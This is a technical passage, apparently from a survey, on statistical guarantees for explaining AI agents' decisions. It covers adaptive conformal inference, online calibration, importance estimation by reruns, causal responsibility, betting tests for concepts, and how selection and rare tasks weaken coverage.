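Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. The user still picks a target error rate $\alpha$, but the threshold at step $t$ comes from a working level $\alpha_t$, which changes. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ misses the right answer and 0 if it contains it. After each step, the new level is

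$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size that the user chooses. A lower level means a higher threshold and a larger set. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. When the level is below 0, the set contains every candidate, and when it is above 1, the set is empty.

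Suppose the paper-roll attempt starts at $\alpha_1=0.1$, and the sets contain the right label at the first four steps but miss it at steps 5, 6 and 7, when the agent is busy with the drawer. The level rises to 0.12 over the first four steps and falls to −0.015 after the three misses, so the set for the eighth and last step contains every candidate and gives no information about which label is right.

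### Why the average error approaches the target

The proof first shows that the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When the level is below 0, the set contains everything, so a miss can only happen at a level of at least 0. One miss lowers the level by less than $\gamma$, so the level never falls below $-\gamma$. When the level is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the same argument gives the upper bound.

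Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, the gap between the average error and the target satisfies

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

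The bound is deterministic, and it holds however the steps depend on each other. With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, it is $19/T$. After 1,000 steps it is 0.019, so the average error rate lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 30 steps it is 0.63, which allows any error rate from 0 to 73%, so the bound is almost uninformative for short trajectories.

The bound is this loose mainly because it also limits how far the error can fall below the target. To limit only the number of misses, one can use the lower end of the level's range, which gives at most $\alpha T+\alpha_1/\gamma+1-\alpha$ misses in $T$ steps. For 30 steps that is 5.9, so at most five sets can be wrong. This bound is much tighter, but the method meets it by returning every candidate after a few misses.

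### Full and empty sets

A method can ignore the agent and still have an error rate of exactly 10% if it returns every candidate nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference can come close to behaving this way. The table uses $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$.

| Step size $\gamma$ | Bound on the gap after 30 steps | Bound after 1,000 steps | Most misses possible in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
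| 0.005 | 6.03 | 0.181 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.019 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 3 |

A larger step size gives a stronger guarantee but worse sets. At $\gamma=10$, a hit on the first step raises the level to 1.1, so the next set is empty and must miss. The miss lowers the level to −7.9, and eight full sets follow before the level returns to 0.1. If the first step is a miss, nine full sets follow. In both cases, every ten steps include exactly one wrong set and only one set that depends on the scorer.

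Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments because it kept the level fairly stable. They also bounded the error at single steps for data that depend on a hidden, changing state, assuming a fixed scorer and a process that has run long enough to settle. If there is no drift and the working level equals the true error rate, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a step's error rate and the target is at most 16 percentage points for $\gamma=0.05$ and 5 points for $\gamma=0.005$. A smaller $\gamma$ is therefore better for individual sets when the data change slowly, even though it weakens the long-run bound.

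Their experiments suggest that coverage can also stay close to its target over shorter periods. They forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and reported results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed. With the adaptive level, coverage over windows of 500 trading days varied no more than it would if errors were independent with a 10% rate. But coverage varied much more when they used a score that did not divide the forecast error by the predicted volatility.

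Another option is to shrink the step size over time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, even on independent data from a single distribution, a constant step size makes the next set's chance of being right swing forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. With suitably shrinking steps, this chance settles at the target if the distribution of scores also settles, but the threshold reacts more slowly to change. Their version moves the threshold directly. For scores between 0 and 1, its bound is $(1+\eta_1)/(\eta_T T)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size at time $t$. If $\eta_t=0.05\,t^{-0.6}$, the bound is still 1.3 after 1,000 steps.

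### Coverage at different stages of an attempt

Agents' attempts are usually short, so a user would probably carry the level over from one attempt to the next. That makes $T$ large but doesn't spread the errors evenly within each attempt. In the earlier example of drift, right answers scored below 0.5 at the first 40 steps and above 0.5 at the last ten. A 10% error rate means five misses per 50-step attempt. With $\gamma=0.05$ and the pooled calibration scores, the level rarely gets high enough during the first 40 steps to cause a miss, so nearly all five misses fall in the last ten steps. Coverage in those steps is about 50%, hardly better than with a fixed threshold.

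*Coverage You Can Steer* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo et al., 2026) reports this kind of imbalance in a search for small neural networks that can run on microcontrollers. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes network designs, and measuring a design's reward, which combines accuracy with penalties for latency and memory, requires training it. To save training time, a fast model predicts the reward, and a filter adds an offset to the prediction to get an upper bound. The search skips any design whose upper bound is too low. The agent's proposals improve as it learns, so later designs are not exchangeable with the ones used for calibration.

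They updated the offset after every trained design, with a step size of 0.05. Each search proposed 1,000 designs and used the first 100 for calibration. The table gives average coverage over three runs for one family of networks. Coverage is the share of trained designs whose reward did not exceed the bound.

| Target | Updated online | Calibrated once | Recalibrated every 50 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
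| 95% | 94.9% | 92.3% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 81.3% | 93.9% |
| 80% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 87.6% |
| 70% | 70.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The close match in the online column follows almost entirely from the algebra. The gap equals the offset's total change divided by $\gamma T$, regardless of how good the predictions are. With 600 trained designs, an offset that ends 0.06 from where it began gives a gap of 0.2 percentage points. The search results are better evidence that the filter is useful. With the filter, the search skipped 25% to 50% of the designs and still found the same best network as a search without one. On this family, the filter that recalibrated every 50 designs discarded the best network in every run.

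In another set of experiments, the agent built each network layer by layer, and the filter was applied to every partial network, much as an explanation might cover every step of a trajectory. For one family, methods with a single offset and a 90% target covered only 83% to 87% of partial networks with three or four layers, but overcovered deeper ones. Using a separate offset for each depth brought coverage to between 89.3% and 90.2% at all twelve depths. Separate offsets helped much less at the deepest levels of the family with up to 20 layers, where data were scarce because few searches got that far. Coverage at those levels still missed the target by 16 points on average, compared with 17.5 for a single offset.

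Separate levels would help in the drift example too, but each level's $T$ counts only its own updates. A single level for the last ten steps of every attempt gets 1,000 updates from 100 attempts, while a separate level for each step position would need 1,000 attempts to get as many.

### Finding out whether the set was right

The update requires $\text{err}_t$, so someone must know the right answer soon after each step. A forecaster can measure a stock's volatility the next day, but cannot observe the right explanation of an agent's last action in the agent's environment. The annotators of Who&When needed about 27 minutes per failure, and at that rate 1,000 updates would take 450 hours. Gibbs and Candès left delayed and batched answers as an open problem.

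The long-run argument still holds when answers are delayed, as long as every answer eventually arrives. Suppose the answers for a 50-step attempt arrive only when it ends. Up to 50 misses may then lower the level after it has already fallen below 0, so its range widens by about $50\gamma$ on each side instead of $\gamma$. The bound grows from $19/T$ to $68/T$, which is 6.8 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.7 points after 10,000. But the level stays constant during each attempt, so the method adapts only between attempts.

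Checking a random sample of steps takes less work than checking every step. If people check a tenth of 10,000 steps and the level changes only after a checked step, the error rate on the roughly 1,000 checked steps is within about 1.9 percentage points of the target. The error rate on all steps is typically within one percentage point of the rate on the checked steps, provided the steps are chosen at random and independently of the sets.

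The randomness of the sample matters. The architecture search measures rewards only for the designs its filter accepts. Brandimarte and colleagues replayed the filter on searches in which every design had been trained, so they also knew the rewards of the designs it would have skipped. At a 95% target, coverage on the accepted designs was 95.0%, but 6.6% of the skipped designs were worth training. At a 70% target, 19.4% of the skipped designs were. The guarantee applies to the accepted designs, and recovering coverage for all proposals would require training the rest or correcting for the selection. Explanations would have the same problem if people checked only the steps that looked suspicious.

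### Online calibration with language-model agents

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses online calibration to train a policy that decides when to rely on an expensive model. In each of up to four rounds, a small Llama model answers a question, and GPT-4o judges the answer and gives its own. The policy then assigns probabilities to three actions: accept the small model's answer, accept GPT-4o's answer, or go to another round. The system follows every action whose probability reaches a threshold, and all the accepted answers form a prediction set of up to eight answers.

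Training adjusts both the policy and the threshold, updating the threshold once per question using the known right answer. The printed formula raises the threshold after a miss, which would shrink the sets, so its sign is probably a misprint. The alternative in the table trains the policy first and calibrates it afterwards. Costs are for 200 test questions at a 90% target.

| Questions and small model | Joint training: cost, coverage, answers per set | Calibration afterwards: cost, coverage, answers per set |
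|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B | 6.6 cents, 90.2%, 2.35 | 7.8 cents, 90.5%, 2.19 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.1 cents, 90.1%, 3.18 | 8.0 cents, 93.2%, 3.58 |
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | 7.9 cents, 92.0%, 2.14 | 22.3 cents, 90.2%, 4.20 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 cents, 90.1%, 2.66 | 12.1 cents, 91.7%, 2.36 |

Joint training was cheaper in every case, by 11% to 64%. The coverage figures are weak evidence about online calibration, though, because Si and colleagues recalibrated the final policy on 200 held-out questions with ordinary conformal prediction. Si and colleagues also count a question as covered if neither model ever produced the right answer, so the chance that a set contains the right answer can be lower than 90%.

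In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang bound an agent's rate of unsafe behaviour with a smoothed quantile of its last 100 results. They call this "online conformal", but the bound doesn't adjust in response to its own misses, and it relies on a mixing assumption. At a 95% target, they report coverage of 93.7% on coding tasks and 93.9% on web browsing. It is unclear how they calculated these figures, because they define coverage as a share of 20 trials, which would have to be a multiple of 5%.

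### What a version for explanations would need

None of these applications covers explanations. The architecture search covers predicted rewards, the policy for choosing between models uses sets of actions to cover answers, and Zhang and Kang bound a risk.

The simplest online version for the decisive error would update the level once per failed attempt, after a person marks the error, so $T$ would count failures. With the 184 failures in Who&When, $\alpha_1=0.1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and a 90% target, at most 21 sets could miss the error. Coverage would be at least 88.6%, although some sets could contain the whole trajectory. For claims at every step, one could count an attempt as a miss if any of its sets is wrong. If each set is counted separately, a 10% error rate still allows an average of five wrong sets per 50-step attempt.

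A language model could judge every step and provide feedback, but the guarantee would then apply to the model's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

Online calibration is most promising for explanations presented as sufficient for a decision, because a computer can check them. After each decision, the system could rerun the agent with only the passages in the explanation and, if the action changes, include more passages next time. But if the system can check every explanation before anyone reads it, it can discard those that fail, so online calibration is useful only when the checks come later or cover just a sample.

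## Testing or estimating an explanation instead of covering it

Conformal methods, online or not, need correct answers to compare explanations against, and for agents these are hard to obtain and often disputed. Researchers can instead ask questions that can be answered by rerunning the agent. They can estimate how often the agent would have acted differently if a passage had been different, or test whether the action depends on a concept at all. Both approaches have finite-sample guarantees, but neither produces a set that contains the correct explanation with a chosen probability.

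### Estimating an importance score

Suppose we want to know how much the paper-roll agent's turn to the drawer depended on the passage about its search of the third shelf. We stop the agent just before the turn, replace the passage with one drawn at random from a list of plausible alternatives, and let the agent choose again. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th rerun gives a different action and 0 if it doesn't. The passage's importance $\mu$ is the probability that a random alternative changes the action, and the average $\bar X$ of $n$ independent reruns estimates it. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent values between 0 and 1, gives

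$$\mathbb P\big(|\bar X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, we set $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$. Then $\ln 40/0.005\approx 737.8$, so 738 reruns are enough. If the estimate is 0.30, we can say with 95% confidence that between 25% and 35% of the alternatives would change the action.

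Shapley values, a popular importance score from game theory, need more samples. For each sample, we change a random selection of the other passages, then compare the agent's action before and after also changing the passage of interest. The result is −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice as wide as one from 0 to 1, so the same accuracy requires four times as many samples, and each sample requires two reruns.

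| Error | Importance, 95% confidence | Importance, 99% confidence | Shapley value, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 2,952 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 73,778 |

Improving accuracy takes many more extra reruns than raising the confidence level. When estimating the importance of eight passages, keeping all eight errors below 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 1,154 reruns per passage. With very few reruns, the bound is nearly useless. For example, the step rewards that Xiong and colleagues computed from five continuations could be off by as much as 0.61 at 95% confidence.

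Dependence between steps doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because every rerun starts from the same frozen history and the researcher draws the alternatives independently. The guarantee also holds for this particular decision, whereas conformal coverage is an average over decisions. But the guarantee accounts only for the sampling error in $\mu$. A different list of alternatives would give a different $\mu$, and the inequality can't be used to judge which list is better.

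If the agent chooses its actions at random, reruns can disagree even when nothing changes (18% of the time in the earlier example), so one has to compare each score with that rate.

Rerunning one decision takes only the model and its transcript, but measuring the effect on the whole task would require running 738 attempts to completion in a simulator.

### Responsibility in Markov decision processes

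Changing one passage at a time misses causes that can substitute for each other. If two passages mention the drawer, changing either one alone may not alter the action, even though changing both would. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) address this with a definition of cause from Halpern and Pearl. Their agents plan with Markov decision processes, which specify states, actions, rewards and the probability of moving from one state to another.

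In this framework, a set of variables $X$ is a weak cause of an action if there is a "witness" set $W$ of other variables such that changing $W$, or any part of it, leaves the action the same, but changing $X$ as well alters it. The responsibility of $X$ is then $1/(1+|W|)$. Each of the two drawer passages would have a responsibility of 1/2, because each needs the other as a witness.

MeanRESP, an algorithm by Nashed and colleagues, computes responsibility scores by averaging over witness sets and alternative values. In one example, a robot had to reach a goal before it broke down. The scores for its move left were 0.85 for the time remaining, 0.68 for its location and 0.60 for the fact that the location was neither hazardous nor suited to repairs. Such scores explain why the agent chose an action, but Nashed and colleagues point out that the scores can't explain why an action with random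 outcomes turned out as it did.

Checking every witness set quickly becomes infeasible, so the algorithm samples them. Sampling provably never gives a positive score to something that is not a weak cause, because the score stays at zero until the algorithm finds a change that alters the action. This depends on the agent being deterministic, which is the case the paper studies. If an agent picks its actions at random, the action could change by chance, so one changed action would not prove a weak cause.

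Sampling can still miss a cause. If its true responsibility is $\rho$, the probability of missing it after $n$ samples is at most $(1-\rho)^n$. Getting this bound below 5% takes 59 samples for $\rho=0.05$ and 299 for $\rho=0.01$.

They also bound the error in the score itself. With $k$ other variables,

$$\mathbb P\big(|\hat\rho-\rho|\ge\sqrt{\epsilon\rho}\big)\le 2e^{-\epsilon n/3k}.$$

For eight variables and a true score of 0.5, the proposition's bound requires 15,494 samples to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the score is an average over witness sizes, every sample lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 738 samples are enough. The factor $k$ is appropriate for a version of the algorithm that sums the results for different witness sizes. The bound also requires $\epsilon \leq \rho$, a condition the proposition omits.

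According to another proposition, a variable's responsibility never exceeds its Shapley value. This fails when changing the variable can restore the original action. Suppose a robot turns left whenever two switches match, and both are on. Flipping switch A alone stops the left turn, which counts as 1 for both scores. If switch B has already been flipped, flipping A restores the left turn, which counts as −1 for the Shapley value and 0 for responsibility. Averaging the two cases gives a Shapley value of 0 and a responsibility of 1/2.

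In tests on 60 states of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the sampled scores approached the exact ones quickly, but their ranking took longer to settle. When scores are close together, small errors can change their order. An explanation that lists the "top three causes" would therefore need more samples than the bound on each score implies.

The choice of definition can matter more than sampling error. Nashed and colleagues compared two responsibility scores, based on an older and a newer definition of weak cause, in four environments. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, and their correlations with Shapley values ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. More samples would make each score more precise but would not show which one gives the right explanation.

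### Testing by betting

A test needs a null hypothesis, such as "the action does not depend on this concept", and a limit on how often it rejects the null when the null is true. Betting tests measure the evidence against the null with an e-value. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative function of the data whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. By Markov's inequality, the e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ when the null is true. A test that rejects when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

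One can build an e-value by betting against the null. The bettor starts with a wealth of $K_0=1$. In round $t$ the bettor stakes a fraction $v_t$ of it, and the data determine a payoff $\kappa_t$ between −1 and 1, so that

$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t).$$

The game is fair if, under the null, the expected payoff given everything that happened earlier is zero. Expected wealth then stays at 1, and the probability that wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

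Suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. A stopping rule that uses only the past can't make a fair game profitable, so expected wealth after any number of rounds is still 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. A researcher may therefore look at the result after every sample and stop at any time. With an ordinary p-value, looking repeatedly and stopping at the first value below 0.05 pushes the false-alarm rate above 5%.

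For example, eight straight wins with half the wealth at stake multiply the wealth by $1.5^8\approx 25.6$, which is more than the factor of 20 needed to reject at 5%. A bettor who stakes half and wins 80% of rounds typically needs about 16 rounds to reach 20. A bettor who wins only 60% would lose money over time staking half, but would reach 20 in about 150 rounds staking 20%. A poorly chosen stake can make the test miss a real dependence, but it can't raise the false-alarm rate above 5%.

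### Testing whether a concept matters

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) applies betting tests to concepts in image classifiers. The classifier turns each image into an embedding, a vector from which one can compute a score for a class, such as "dog", and a score for each concept. The paper tests three null hypotheses about a concept.

- **Global:** across images, the class score is independent of the concept's score.
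- **Global conditional:** the two are independent given the scores of all the other concepts.
- **Local:** for one image, with some other concepts held at their observed values, also holding this concept at its observed value leaves the distribution of the class score unchanged.

The global test swaps the concept's score between paired images. If the null is true, the swapped pairings look like the real ones. A function learned from earlier images rates how typical each pairing looks, and the bettor wins when the real pairings rate higher. The conditional test replaces the concept's score with a random draw from its distribution given the other concepts. The local test draws two embeddings, one with the concept held fixed and one without, and compares the class scores they produce.

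An explanation usually names several concepts, so Teneggi and Sulam also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of named concepts that are wrong. With 20 concepts and a 5% limit, the first concept named needs a wealth of 400, the second 200, and the twentieth 20. The limit holds under any dependence between the tests.

On synthetic data with known answers, the tests kept their false-alarm rates below 5% and rejected sooner when the dependence was stronger. But a version of the conditional test with an unsuitable similarity measure never rejected, however strong the dependence was. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unimportant.

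They also trained a network to count coloured digits in images where the number of green fives affected the number of red threes only if orange threes were present. The local test correctly found the green fives important for the network's count of red threes only in images with orange threes. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential pixels, marked only the red threes.

Results on animal photographs are weaker. For each of ten species, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks, and counted each method's top ten as important. The average F1 score was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a concept bottleneck model. Picking ten at random would give 0.50. The comparison is also imperfect, because a classifier may ignore an attribute the animal has. On bird photographs the local test scored between 0.88 and 0.93, but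 there it used human annotations of the concepts instead of the model's own concept scores.

Rejecting the global null shows only that a concept and the output vary together. The paper-roll agent might act differently in bathrooms because its tasks there are different. The conditional test rules out this explanation only if the task is among the listed concepts. The local test feeds new embeddings to the classifier, but fixing one concept also shifts any unlisted properties that tend to occur with it.

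When conformal p-values decide which candidates stay in a prediction set, each null hypothesis is that a given candidate is the right answer, and the right answer stays in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Here, each null hypothesis is that a given concept does not matter. The procedure limits how often it names concepts that don't matter, but not how often it leaves out concepts that do.

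### Test samples from one trajectory

The betting test requires the expected payoff to be zero given the past, which can hold even if the samples aren't independent. Independent images satisfy this condition, but consecutive steps of a trajectory may not, because swapping a concept between two steps can produce a sequence that the agent would never generate.

Suppose an agent alternates between "look" and "move", and a lamp it never notices is on at every other step. In half of all trajectories the lamp is on when the agent looks, and in the other half it is on when the agent moves. At a random step of a random trajectory, the lamp and the action are independent, so the global null is true. But within any one trajectory, the action can be predicted perfectly from the lamp. After a few steps the bettor has learned the pattern and wins every later round, so the test rejects a true null almost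 every time. Taking one random step from each independent trajectory restores the guarantee but requires many trajectories.

The conditional test could in principle work within a trajectory if it drew each replacement from the concept's distribution given the other concepts and the whole history. But a transcript usually determines whether the agent has searched all the shelves. When it does, the replacement always equals the original, so every payoff is zero and the test never rejects.

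If a researcher can edit the transcript, a better option is to toss a coin at each step to decide whether a particular sentence appears, and have the bettor guess the toss from the agent's action. If the sentence has no effect on the action, the guess is right with probability 1/2 regardless of what happened earlier. The game is therefore fair even though the steps depend on each other, and a single long trajectory may be enough for the test. Rejecting the null would show that the sentence affected the action at some step in that trajectory, but not at which one.

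The local test also avoids the problem, because it draws fresh samples for one fixed decision. It requires generating realistic embeddings with the chosen concept values. Teneggi and Sulam estimate such conditional distributions from data in most of their image experiments, so the false-alarm guarantee is only approximate there. Testing an agent would require a sampler for histories or activations, which is probably harder to estimate than one for about 20 concept scores.

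### Choosing concepts with a bounded loss of reward

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) bounds how much reward an agent loses if it observes only a few concepts. The method selects at most $k$ concepts from a bank of yes-or-no concepts and trains a new agent that decides from those alone.

Their measure of a good choice uses Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with each later step's reward multiplied by another factor of $\gamma<1$. The abstraction error $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in Q-value, for any action, between two states that the chosen concepts fail to tell apart. From any starting state, the best agent restricted to these concepts then loses at most

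$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best unrestricted agent.

One of their examples shows how loose this bound can be. An agent on a ring of four positions earns 1 per step at positions 1 and 3 and can stay or move either way. With $\gamma=0.9$, total reward is at most 10. The concept "the position is even" has an abstraction error of 0, so the agent loses nothing. The concept "the position is divisible by 3" does not distinguish positions 1, 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 at position 1 and 8.1 at position 2, so $\epsilon=1.9$ and the bound is 380, although the actual loss is at most 0.9.

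Raman and colleagues also prove that their selection algorithm, DRS, finds the concepts with the smallest possible abstraction error. If the estimated Q-values are off by at most $\delta$, the error grows by at most $4\delta$. However, the proof of optimality requires the algorithm to separate pairs of states strictly in order of their difference in Q-value. In their experiments, they drop this requirement as too pessimistic and instead have the algorithm separate at least 75% of the state pairs that call for different actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to the version they tested. They also compute the differences from states visited in sample runs, so the measured error may miss a pair with a larger difference that never came up in those runs.

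No such guarantee is possible if the concept labels can be wrong in the worst possible way, because misreading each relevant concept in a single state is enough to make the two most different states look identical.

With perfect concept labels and a quarter of the available concepts, DRS earned more reward than three simpler selection rules in four of five environments, but it did poorly in Pong. Its lead over the best of those rules ranged from 5% in the video game Boxing to 159% in the pole-balancing task CartPole.

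This agent depends on its concepts by design, which a probe on an existing agent can't ensure. But the explanation applies to the new agent, not the one it replaces. When a neural network predicted the concepts, the agent received unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no values, so the scores could have carried other information. The bound also concerns only reward. Several sets of concepts can have an abstraction error of zero and explain the same action differently, and the bound can't be used to choose between them.

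## Which trajectories, steps and versions of the agent the guarantee covers

Each guarantee holds for new cases only if they arise in a particular way, and the approaches differ most in this requirement. The table compares the approaches, with $1-\alpha$ as the coverage target.

| Approach | Exchangeable unit or other assumption | What it guarantees | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
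| Calibrating on whole trajectories | Old and new trajectories are exchangeable | The set contains the decisive error, or all the steps' right answers, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over trajectories | The decisive error, or the right answer at every step, in each calibration trajectory |
| Labelling single steps | New successful steps are exchangeable with successful calibration steps, and failing steps with failing ones | Separate limits on how often successful steps get the label "failure" and failing steps the label "success" | Correct labels for the calibration steps, and several continuations from every step |
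| Ordinary calibration with a bound on dependence | The scores' distribution is stable and their dependence fades | Average coverage of $1-\alpha$ minus a limited loss | Right answers at many earlier steps, and a limit on the dependence |
| Online thresholds | None | A share of wrong sets close to $\alpha$ over a long run | The right answer after each step, or for a random sample of steps |
| Estimating importance | Independent reruns of one decision | An estimate within a chosen margin of the true score, with a chosen confidence | The agent's action in each rerun |
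| Testing by betting | Zero expected payoff if the concept does not matter | A limited chance of naming a concept that does not matter | The concept, or a random edit, and the agent's action in each round |

Calibrated sets take less work per explanation than importance estimates because one calibration set serves many new trajectories. But the guarantee requires the new trajectories to resemble those in the calibration set. They may not if a task is rare, someone chose which trajectories to explain, the agent has changed, or someone acted on an earlier explanation.

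### Rare tasks behind a good average

Suppose 90% of failed trajectories come from common tasks and 10% from a rare type of task, such as heating something. The right answers' nonconformity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75 on common tasks and between 0.4 and 0.9 on rare ones. With a very large calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.70. This threshold covers 93.3% of the right answers on common tasks but only 60% on rare ones.

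| Calibration | Threshold, common tasks | Threshold, rare tasks | Coverage, common tasks | Coverage, rare tasks | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 90% target | 0.70 | 0.70 | 93.3% | 60% | 90% |
| A threshold for each task type, 90% target | 0.675 | 0.85 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One threshold, 99% target | 0.85 | 0.85 | 100% | 90% | 99% |

Calibrating each task type separately solves the problem. Shuffling the heating trajectories among themselves does not change the joint distribution or which trajectories involve heating. The heating trajectories are therefore exchangeable, so the usual rank argument applies within the group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any groups the user chooses without looking at the calibration data.

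Each group needs its own calibration cases, and a 90% target requires at least nine. If one failure in ten is of the rare type, the user therefore needs about 90 labelled failures. The 184 failures in Who&When would include about 18 of that type, one too few for a 95% target. With only nine cases, the group's true coverage would be below 80% for about 13% of calibration sets.

Grouping by time step takes fewer trajectories, because each trajectory supplies a case for every step it reaches. Late steps need the most trajectories, because fewer of them last that long. If one trajectory in five reaches step 50, collecting nine cases for that step takes about 45 trajectories. Collecting nine for each of six equally common task types takes about 270.

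In a version called Mondrian conformal prediction, groups can also depend on the right answer, and each candidate has to pass the threshold for its own group. For example, one could calibrate separately for decisive errors in the first, middle and last third of a trajectory. This would expose a weakness of left filtration, which misses every error at step 1 even when its average coverage is 90%. All calibration errors at step 1 have an infinite score, so a separate threshold for them would also be infinite, and every set would include step 1.

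### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

A user would want 90% coverage for the paper-roll trajectory itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this for every individual case and every data distribution without returning uninformative sets. Their theorem applies when each exact case has probability zero, as with continuous measurements. Suppose a method had this guarantee, and take any case $x$ and any candidate answer $y$, however implausible.

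1. Alter the real distribution slightly, so that with a small probability $\epsilon$ the case is $x$ and its right answer is $y$.
2. Under the altered distribution, $x$ has a positive probability and its right answer is always $y$. The method must therefore include $y$ in the set for $x$ with probability at least 0.9.
3. Among $n$ calibration cases, the alteration affects none with probability at least $1-n\epsilon$. The method then receives the same data as it would under the real distribution, so under the real distribution it must include $y$ with probability at least $0.9-n\epsilon$.
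4. Since $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 0.9.

Each step of an eight-step trajectory would therefore be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set would contain at least 7.2 steps on average. Returning all eight steps 90% of the time and none otherwise would achieve the same 90% coverage and 7.2-step average. The result holds even if the real data are easy, because the method must also meet the guarantee on hard data.

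An agent's transcript is text, so the same transcript can occur more than once. A user could in principle calibrate separately for each transcript, but a 90% target would require at least nine labelled copies of each. Long transcripts almost never repeat, so the argument above applies to them with little change.

A more modest aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, without naming the groups in advance. Calibrating for 99% coverage overall achieves this, because even if every miss falls in one such group, the misses are at most 1% of all cases and so at most 10% of the group. But this requires at least 99 calibration trajectories and makes the sets for common tasks larger than necessary, as in the last row of the table. For numerical answers, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average interval length, which implies that no distribution-free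 method can do much better. Naming the important groups in advance is therefore worthwhile.

One can measure how much coverage varies across task types for a given agent by calibrating a single threshold and reporting test coverage for each type. With 100 test failures of each type, the standard error is about three percentage points when coverage is 90%, so a drop to 60% would be detectable. Feng and colleagues have enough synthetic failures to compute coverage by error position without new annotation.

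### Explaining only failed or flagged trajectories

People usually read explanations of trajectories that failed, set off an alarm or cost a lot of money, not randomly chosen ones. If a method has 90% coverage over all trajectories and an alarm flags 20% of them, all the misses could be among the flagged ones, and half the explanations of flagged trajectories would then be wrong. If the alarm flags 10% or fewer, all of those explanations could be wrong and the overall guarantee would still hold.

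This worst case is unlikely, but some loss of coverage is plausible, because an unusual trajectory is more likely both to trigger an alarm and to be scored incorrectly. Selecting by apparent certainty can also reduce coverage. Suppose half the prediction sets contain a single step and are right 82% of the time, and the rest contain several steps and are right 98% of the time. Average coverage is 90%, but a developer who acts only on the single-step sets gets 82%.

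The fix is to apply the same selection rule to the calibration cases and compute the threshold only from those it selects. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores coverage among selected cases if the rule doesn't depend on the order of the data. As with task types, shuffling the selected cases doesn't change which cases the rule selects, so they remain exchangeable.

A rule that flags 5% of trajectories needs about 180 calibration runs to produce nine flagged ones. But if the rule uses only the transcript, annotators need to label only those nine.

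Some selection rules, such as "explain the ten most suspicious attempts this week", also depend on other new trajectories. In that case, the right calibration set contains each calibration trajectory that would have made the top ten in place of the new one, with the rest of the week's attempts held fixed. Selection is harder to reproduce when an engineer opens whatever looks interesting. The best approach then is probably to mix calibration trajectories into the same queue and use the ones the engineer opens.

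Feng and colleagues partly match the selection, because they calibrate on failures and explain failures. But on their benchmarks, a known answer determines which attempts failed. A deployed system may have to rely on a language model as a judge, which will sometimes mislabel a successful attempt as a failure. Such an attempt has no decisive error, so no set of steps can be correct. The candidates would have to include "no decisive error", and the calibration set would have to include some of these mislabeled attempts.

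Researchers could test for the selection problem by labeling a random sample of flagged trajectories and another of unflagged ones, then comparing coverage in the two samples under a threshold calibrated on all trajectories. If coverage is the same, the extra calibration is unnecessary.

### Correcting for a new mix of tasks

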